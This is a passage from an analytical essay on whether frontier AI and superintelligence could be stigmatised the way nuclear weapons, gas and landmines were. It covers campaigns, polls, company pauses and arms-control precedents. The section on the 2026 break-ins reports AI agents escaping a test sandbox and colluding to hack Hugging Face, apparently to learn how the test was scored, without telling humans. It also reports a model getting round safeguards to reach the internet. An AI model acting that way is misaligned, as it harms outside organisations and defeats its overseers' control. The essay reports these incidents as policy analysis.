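The best-known effort is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its single sentence, given in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, were also among them.

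The statement's conditions make it easier to sign but weaker as a source of stigma. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said it wasn't a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. The stigma against nerve gas, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether chemists could make it safer. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, went further than most and called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

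The non-profit ControlAI wants a treaty banning superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), proposes that the United States ban it at home and then form a group of countries that would use sanctions and export controls to deter anyone else from building it. He says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. A legislator gives up little by signing such a warning, but politicians don't usually endorse an idea they expect voters to laugh at.

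The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, goes further. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would limit the computing power used to train a model to less than GPT-4, released in 2023, is thought to have needed. It would also require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips and ban some research. These rules would outlaw much of what AI companies already do, because MIRI doesn't trust anyone to recognise the last safe step in AI development.

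Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that a bomb is at least a tool that can't improve itself or resist being shut down. He also tries to redefine "sovereignty", which governments use to mean having national models. Browne says true AI sovereignty means that humans stay in control. He therefore wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then recruit other countries. Britain would be giving up more than most, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

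Some legislators have moved from statements to bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

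### Against going too fast

The complaint about speed took its slogan from a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the slogan two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He asked for outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting.

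On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law to slow it down. The law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This plan is vaguer than Amodei's. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

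A norm against racing may even give prestige to slow and careful developers, which is why campaigners for a ban distrust it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, warn that Amodei's law could amount to "safety-washing", letting companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. Sanders similarly argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

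### Shaming the builders

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks stigma could do more than a law to slow AI. In May 2023 he predicted a "moral backlash" in which the public would come to see AI researchers as evil. He has since argued that regulation can't work without such a backlash. He says laws depend on police and officials being willing to use force against people with strong reasons to disobey, which they won't do unless they believe the law is righteous.

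Miller expects the stigma to work in four ways. Friends, partners and landlords would shun researchers, who are used to being admired, and many researchers would take other well-paid technical jobs. Investors would avoid AI as some avoid tobacco and weapons. Suppliers of chips, legal services and office space would fear being stigmatized too. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws. He insists that this must happen without violence.

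Critics reply that it's too early to call anyone evil. If most people don't yet think an activity is wrong, the accusation makes them decide whether the accused or the accuser is the villain. They will often side against a small movement, as they tend to when vegans condemn everyone who eats meat. Miller answers that most people are already worried about AI but don't realise they are in the majority. If he's right, the campaign has the same problem Kennedy had with American science, because stigma, like prestige, depends on what people think others believe.

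The movement also depends on warnings from the people Miller would shame. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies had to warn Congress before it acted, and by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Engineers who felt under attack might issue fewer warnings. Those who quit would probably be the most scrupulous, so their companies might become more reckless. Miller himself observes that the researchers who remain in academic fields that have been attacked for decades are thick-skinned and disagreeable.

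Amodei objects that vilification polarises people. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 had used off-putting language and demanded extreme measures, and he blamed them for a backlash that made AI risk a partisan issue. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that Amodei is committed to racing, and that technology enthusiasts read Amodei's essay as placing him sensibly between two extremes. That middle position is convenient for the head of an AI company, but he could still be right about the backlash.

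I find the point about insiders the most persuasive, because so much of the public case against superintelligence relies on what people in the industry have said. The point is weaker against a campaign aimed only at company leaders. The suffragette Constance Lytton made a similar distinction when she wrote kindly of the policemen and prison guards who handled her and blamed the people in charge.

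### The break-ins of 2026

Campaigns for new norms often need a shock, and opponents of nuclear weapons got one in the hydrogen bomb test of 1954. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

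Campaigners used the attack immediately. Sanders (2026) opened *Pause AI Development NOW* with messages the agents had sent one another, including "Go. Sacrifice final now." He stressed that no agent had told a human what was happening. He and Casar introduced their bill the same month. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) told governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

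The attack also changed minds inside the industry. Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for his call to slow down. The other is that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

But nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal. Surgeons could show diplomats what a landmine does to a leg, but a hacked server arouses little sympathy. The break-ins also don't necessarily discredit frontier AI as a whole. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that ordinary negligence could explain them. People who see them that way will want better security but may not object to the next model.

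OpenAI did slow down. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, Axios reported. In September an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

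OpenAI had good reasons to hold back that had little to do with disgrace. It couldn't reliably contain its own models, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. These decisions may therefore be weaker evidence of a stigma than they appear, though they seem to be the strongest available because the company gave up something it wanted and could have had.

The federal government mostly left oversight to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump told reporters that the companies would "self-police", according to Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). He had already rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The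 Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The accord may make companies somewhat more careful, but an invitation to sign it at the White House is an honour that governments don't usually give to people in a disgraced trade.

Other governments have shown more concern. In September several world leaders called for restraint in speeches at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were now urgent.

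### What the polls measure

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by the AP-NORC polling centre in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. The answers depend on what the pollster asks about.

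| Poll | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Fortune) | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | AI is bad for society | 57% |
| The same | AI is good for them personally | 50% |
| The same | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Georgia voters, October 2026 (Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% |
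| Future of Life Institute, 2025 (Hardin) | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% |

Campaigners sometimes read too much into such figures. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but someone can want regulation and still want their country to win that race.

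Superintelligence seems to attract more opposition than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters in an October survey opposed companies building it. Americans wanted to slow AI development as a whole but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The campaigns against superintelligence want people to make roughly this distinction.

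It's hard to tell whether the break-ins changed public opinion. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. That is well below AP-NORC's 64%, but the two polls questioned different groups, so the difference doesn't show a trend.

The polls lend some support to Amodei's fear of polarisation. In the Ipsos poll 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, and a narrow majority of Republicans thought AI was good for society. But in Georgia majorities in both parties wanted more regulation, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats.

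These results show that people are afraid of AI, but people can fear a technology without thinking less of those who build it. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican from Toccoa, Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and talks to it about her travel plans. She also finds it frightening how much it might know about her and wants both the government and the companies to be accountable, but she doesn't sound ashamed of using it. To measure stigma, pollsters would have to ask different questions, such as whether people would be embarrassed if their daughter went to work for OpenAI.

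Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of a stigma. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, but opponents in Georgia mostly cited the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. Many people object to new airports for similar reasons without thinking flying is shameful. Enough local objections could still slow frontier AI, even without a stigma.

### Jobs and money

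If frontier AI development were becoming disreputable, we would expect people to leave it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reports that he left before his shares had vested, so the decision probably cost him money. Alberto credits his resignation with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But one resignation doesn't show that many people are leaving, and Coxon left because he feared what AI might do, which is different from being ashamed of his job.

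Reputation does affect where AI researchers choose to work. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may cite the practice partly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even sincere recruits are leaving or turning down one frontier developer to work for another. So far moral concern has helped Anthropic hire people to build frontier AI, whereas Miller expected it to drive them out of the field.

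Investors show no sign of embarrassment either. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, now calls it a trillion-dollar company. A high valuation doesn't rule out a stigma, since tobacco companies are disreputable and still make money for their shareholders. But the funding shortage that Miller predicted hasn't happened.

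### Boasting about going slowly

The clearest change is in how company leaders talk about speed. Miotti quotes Sam Altman's earlier description of OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. In November 2026, Altman and his co-author wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman saying that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more. He admitted that this wasn't a natural position for him.

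Companies even advertise the sacrifices they make by going slowly. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the start of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei stressed that no security incident had forced the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, and it evidently expects people to admire this.

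Amodei's reason for not stopping altogether, that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, sounds like the American excuse for keeping landmines in Korea. But he isn't apologising for building AI, since he also says that it will bring great benefits and that Anthropic can build it safely. Outside a few companies, speed still impresses people, and Trump and Mark Zuckerberg still describe AI development as a race. Even Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, said that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

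Calls for restraint can also serve the companies that make them. A company in the lead loses little if everyone slows down together. A rich company can afford expensive audits more easily than a small competitor can, and a reputation for caution may reassure potential shareholders. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. This is a fair request, but such standards would also protect OpenAI's business.

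A norm promoted for selfish reasons can still have value. The Soviet campaign against nuclear weapons was self-serving too, and it still helped to create the taboo. Critics can also hold a company to its public promises, as they did with American officials over landmines. thezvi is already doing this to Anthropic, complaining that the outside evaluators haven't received the full "employee-like access" that the company promised.

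Bullock's criticism is more serious. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says passing a strong law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill his essay describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it. He predicts that it won't, but says he would love to be wrong.

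## Which lessons from weapons carry over to frontier AI?

Opponents of superintelligence often point to technologies that governments have banned. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology before it exists. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on superintelligence and the law, lists human cloning and chemical and biological weapons as red lines that countries have drawn. Frontier AI shares only some features with each of these cases, so the relevance of the bans depends on which features made them possible.

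### Seven features compared

The entries for frontier AI are rough judgements, and some could change within a few years.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Gas | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | Yes, in many countries | Few that anyone can confirm | Few so far |
| Clear line | Yes | Mostly, apart from tear gas | Yes in the slogan, less so in the definitions | No | No |
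| Military value | Very high | Limited | Moderate | High | High |
| Civilian benefit | None from the weapon itself | None from the weapon itself | None | Little | Very large |
| Substitutes | Few for deterrence | Many | Some | Remote control, unless the enemy jams it | Partly, older and specialised models |
| Builders | Nine governments | Governments with a chemical industry | About a dozen countries, once over fifty | Many armies and companies | A few companies |
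| Ease of checking | Fairly good | Fairly good, with inspections | Moderate, since members report their stocks | Very poor | Possible for large data centres, poor for software |

The biggest difference between frontier AI and these weapons is probably AI's civilian benefits. Nobody had to give up a medical treatment or a useful office tool to renounce landmines, and governments could ban poison gas and still keep their chemical factories.

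Frontier AI's small number of builders is its most favourable feature for creating a stigma, but those builders are companies. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies will probably keep advancing AI whatever governments do. This makes a treaty harder to enforce. But a company's staff can leave, and so can its customers, which a secret weapons laboratory doesn't have.

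### Horror against usefulness

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts at arms control from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster bombs. They argue that governments want to restrict a weapon when its perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians, or threatens to upset the political order. But military value matters most, because governments care most about their own security.

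Their main example is the contrast between nuclear weapons and gas. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but countries keep them because nothing else is as effective. Gas is also useful because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe and aim. But most governments don't think this advantage justifies the suffering or the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

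On this test, frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons than gas, because governments expect it to be extremely useful and its worst harms are still predictions. The Tokugawa shoguns set an older, more encouraging precedent when they effectively stopped firearms production in Japan for about 250 years to keep political control. A government that feared losing power to a superintelligence would have a similar motive. But the shoguns ruled the whole country and had little to fear from foreign armies, whereas the United States and China each worry about what the other is building.

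Scharre and Lamberth also doubt that shame restrains anyone in wartime. They say armies hold back because they fear enemy reprisal, not "international opprobrium". Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, supports this with James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep their promises.

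Fear of reprisal may not help much with superintelligence, because threatening to build it too won't deter a government that expects whoever finishes first to win outright. But companies train frontier models mostly in peacetime, when governments have more time to worry about what others think. Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules also work better in peacetime, and when only two countries have to agree, as with the American and Soviet missile treaties. Frontier AI is fairly close to meeting both conditions.

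It's easy to decide afterwards how horrible or useful a weapon seemed, which weakens their test. In the First World War, German soldiers carried bayonets with a serrated edge for sawing wood. The bayonets got such a bad reputation that British and French troops reportedly tortured and killed prisoners who had one, and Germany withdrew them. Scharre and Lamberth accept that the way weapons come to seem inhumane is "not always logical", which is close to Price's view of gas. Campaigners may therefore be able to make frontier AI seem more horrible. They could also try to make it seem less useful, as the Red Cross did with landmines.

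### Whether anyone could check

Scharre and Lamberth say that besides wanting a limit, governments must know exactly what it forbids, be able to obey it, and have some way to tell whether others are obeying it. It helps if only a few countries have to agree.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Researchers have no comparable instrument for telling whether an AI model is dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre add that a government could change its software as soon as the inspectors left.

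Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which makes it easier to detect. Lamberth and Scharre think chip controls could work despite some smuggling, since a few chips wouldn't be enough to train such a model. But developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. Between 2012 and 2021, the amount needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. Others can also steal or copy a trained model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

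Many arms control agreements have operated without inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues say the norm against cluster bombs has imposed "real reputational costs" on countries that use them, even though the United States, Russia and China never signed the treaty banning them. They don't say what those costs were, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs openly.

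A norm against cluster bombs can survive some cheating, because a hidden stockpile does limited damage. Since a norm against superintelligence can't survive similar cheating, it needs better checks than many successful weapons bans have had.

### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three lessons from nuclear arms control. It applies them to military AI, so they need some adjustment for frontier models.

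A norm can slow a weapon's spread if governments build it into institutions. McNamara thinks the same process could stigmatise unethical AI practices (*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for stopping more countries from building dangerous AI, but less so for preventing superintelligence altogether, because five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty existed.

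Maas also argues that organised groups of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can get arms control started. The physicist Leo Szilard made an early attempt to organise scientists to keep research that could lead to an atomic bomb secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Katja Grace, which found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though he probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

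AI researchers get attention easily, but McNamara warns that they are more influenced by commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. He credits experts who criticised voluntary guidelines with helping to secure America's first binding AI safety rules in October 2023. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order containing those rules, so the experts' success depended on who was president.

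Maas's remaining lesson concerns "normal accidents", the failures that very complex systems will eventually have even with careful operators. He concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI are largely inadequate. This lesson probably carries over best, because it's about complex systems in general, not nuclear weapons in particular. It also makes it harder to condemn only racing. If serious accidents are unavoidable, a slow developer may eventually have one too, and it would make more sense to condemn the system itself.

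### Dasdan's eight comparisons

Dasdan is more pessimistic. His eight comparisons with weapons that governments have partly managed to control all go against AI.

| Respect | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible, by how far a country enriches uranium | Impossible |
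| Checking | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software that outsiders can't observe |
| Cost to reputation | High | High in his table, mixed in his text | Low, because leading brings prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Warning time | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military | Military | Military and economic |

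He wrote this working paper with help from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which he says demonstrates the pressure to use AI that he describes. This calls for some caution, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. For example, his table and text contradict each other on the reputation of nuclear weapons. The text is more accurate, since the stigma is mainly against using the weapons.

The comparison also makes AI look worse than it is. Strategic value, the difficulty of separating civilian from military use, and mixed motives all largely reflect AI's usefulness to both businesses and armies. Dasdan calls barriers to entry low, yet puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. His argument that these barriers may fall is stronger, because in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with much less computing power.

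The short warning time is a problem. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that the technology may have advanced by the time negotiators reach agreement. But a norm can form without decades of experience, since governments condemned gas shells before anyone had developed one.

Reputation is the entry in Dasdan's table that matters most for stigma. Dasdan treats AI's prestige as an obstacle to restraint. That is a fair description of the present, but campaigners are trying to make AI less prestigious. A similar table in 1960 might have listed prestige as a reason nobody could stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

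Dasdan says what would prove him wrong, such as a voluntary pause that major developers keep up for at least 12 months and that others can verify. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 fell far short of this.

### Choosing something narrower than AI

A stigma on all AI would be hopeless. Scharre and Lamberth write that "'No AI' lacks the clarity of 'no gas'", and compare such a pledge to nineteenth-century governments promising "no industrialization". Those governments tried to ban some products of industry, such as gas shells and expanding bullets, but they kept their railways and factories.

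Superintelligence is a more promising target for the same reason, since nobody would have to give up AI they already rely on. About 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?*. It's hard to imagine nearly as many scientists, politicians and religious leaders agreeing to condemn AI in general.

It is hard to tell when someone has built a superintelligent model. Existing models are already better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a company could keep denying that its newest model qualifies by pointing to something it does badly. By the time everyone agreed that a model was superintelligent, it might be too late to act.

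A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to measure, but it would need regular changes as developers learned to train models more efficiently. It would also be a poor basis for a stigma, because few people would feel moral disgust at the number of calculations used to train a model.

The landmine treaty suggests a way to combine a simple principle with technical rules. Scharre and Lamberth note that it seems to ban mines without exception, but its definitions contain complicated exceptions. They think the drafters understood that a complete prohibition would do more to stigmatise the weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly forbids countries to develop superintelligence "by any means" in its first article, and deals with chips and research in other provisions. Campaigners could condemn superintelligence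 while inspectors enforced the technical limits.

But detailed definitions are risky for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Germany, for example, got round a ban on gas shells by releasing the gas from cylinders. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise governments to base bans on what a new weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers does. For AI, this would mean condemning any attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not it succeeds.

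Some companies state their intentions openly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investments. If such announcements became disgraceful, companies could do the same work under another name. The stigma would still have some effect, because a company or government can't gain much prestige from a goal it has to hide.

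Another possible target for stigma is uncontrolled self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people really directing the work. The norm would apply to what a company does, so nobody would have to agree on how intelligent the resulting system was. But AI already helps to build new AI, and its share of the work can grow gradually. A company could also keep a person in charge who approved every step without understanding it, much as a soldier might approve targets with only seconds to check them.

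Developers might also cross either line by accident. Lamberth and Scharre argue that rules that can be broken by accident are hard to maintain, and cite the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI company could likewise train a model that turned out much more capable than expected. A norm based on intentions would excuse an honest mistake, but the model would be as dangerous as one built deliberately.

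Rendall and colleagues suggest that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. They mention writers who favour forms of AI that give defenders an advantage. Governments could compete for prestige by building these, which might make it easier to stop boasting about more dangerous kinds.

### A simple model of a government's choice

The following example is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government builds frontier AI if

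m + w[p(1 − q) − kq] > 0

Here m is its net material gain from building, and w is the weight it gives to reputation. A share q of its audience condemns building, and the rest admires it. Admiration brings a reward p, and condemnation brings a penalty k.

Let w = 1, p = 4 and k = 6, so that condemnation hurts the government more than admiration helps it. The condition then becomes m + 4 − 10q > 0, and the government stops building once q exceeds (m + 4)/10.

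- With m = 0, the government wants only prestige, and it stops once more than 40% of its audience condemns building.
- With m = 3, it stops once more than 70% does.
- With m = 10, it never stops, because even universal condemnation costs it only 6.

Stigma therefore deters prestige-seekers first. The government with no material reason to build frontier AI gives up even if as much as 60% of its audience still admires it, but a government that expects a large economic or military advantage continues even when its whole audience disapproves.

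That result depends partly on how much governments care about their reputation. If w rises to 2, the government with m = 10 stops once 90% of its audience condemns building, and the one with m = 3 stops at 55%. The pure prestige-seeker still stops at 40%, since it cares only about its reputation.

The model gives everyone's opinion equal weight, but a government may care much more about voters or a powerful ally than about distant countries. In the model, condemnation always hurts, although some leaders gain support at home by defying foreigners. It also treats building as a yes-or-no choice, so it doesn't separate careful developers from reckless ones. It describes governments, while companies build most frontier AI.

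The values also affect one another. A rival's progress can raise m by making a government more afraid of falling behind. Sanctions can lower m, and they are easier for governments to organise against something their citizens already condemn. As q grows, more people may join in simply because others have, as in the cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

Campaigners who warn about superintelligence are trying to change m as well as q. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing is against a country's interest. If a government thought a superintelligence was so likely to escape its control that m fell below −4, it wouldn't build one even if its entire audience admired it for trying.

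## Would a stigma on frontier AI be seen as a way to keep others down?

A government can dismiss a stigma if its accusers seem to be protecting their own position. India did this for decades with nuclear weapons, complaining of "nuclear apartheid" because five countries kept the bomb while telling everyone else that wanting one was irresponsible. Latecomers to frontier AI could make a similar complaint if the United States and China condemned their projects while keeping the best models and chips.

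### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

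In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to help the others develop nuclear energy and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country accepted, but the promise to negotiate had no deadline. The treaty's original term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members made it permanent. After that, non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five kept their weapons.

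### India's case for its tests

India tested five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests. He argued from the principle that every country's security matters equally. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West. He said India would accept either "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world".

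Singh pointed out that most of the world already had nuclear protection. Russia and China had their own weapons, and American weapons protected Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out, an arrangement he called "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". The division didn't follow race exactly, since Japan and South Korea were protected. Singh also worried about China in particular, which had attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and which he accused of helping Pakistan build one.

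India's record suggests that its objection to unequal rules was at least partly sincere. In 1954 it called for an end to nuclear tests, and in 1965 it called for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also joined the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which bind all their members alike. India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons in 1997 and had destroyed it by 2009.

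But India also wanted the standing that came with the bomb. Singh insisted that India tested for security and not domestic politics, arguing that a single small explosion would have been enough to please voters. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests both to a new consensus about security and to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". Singh himself called nuclear weapons "a key indicator of state power" and asked why India should devalue its own. He complained about the "closed club" of great powers, and one of his article's headings is "Join the Club".

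Some people in the region rejected the whole argument. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian wrote that India had become safer over the previous decade as its relations with China and other neighbours improved. He listed the fight against "nuclear apartheid" among the claims of "the bomb's apologists", and said India had betrayed its own view that nuclear deterrence was abhorrent.

### Who can be trusted with a bomb

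Gusterson argues that Western talk about proliferation assumes "we" can be trusted with nuclear weapons and "they" can't. He borrows the idea of orientalism from the literary scholar Edward Said, who argued that Westerners see themselves as rational and honest and imagine the East as impulsive and devious. Gusterson finds this assumption on the left as well as the right. Kenneth Adelman, an official under President Reagan, feared that "some miserable Third World country" would use the bomb out of "desperation or incivility". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked for disarmament for decades, wanted nuclear weapons to stay with "more responsible countries" to deter the others.

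Gusterson then argues that the usual objections to Indian and Pakistani nuclear weapons also apply to the West. After India's 1974 test, an official in Washington said, "I don't see how this is going to grow more rice." But the United States later spent a larger share of its national income on its armed forces than India did, while an estimated two million Americans were homeless. Experts also worried that Indian and Pakistani missiles would arrive too fast for leaders to think, whereas the superpowers had half an hour. Gusterson replies that American and Soviet submarines could fire from near each other's coasts.

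These comparisons expose a double standard, but they don't show that an Indian or Pakistani bomb is safe. If the superpowers might also have launched in a panic, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should have the weapons.

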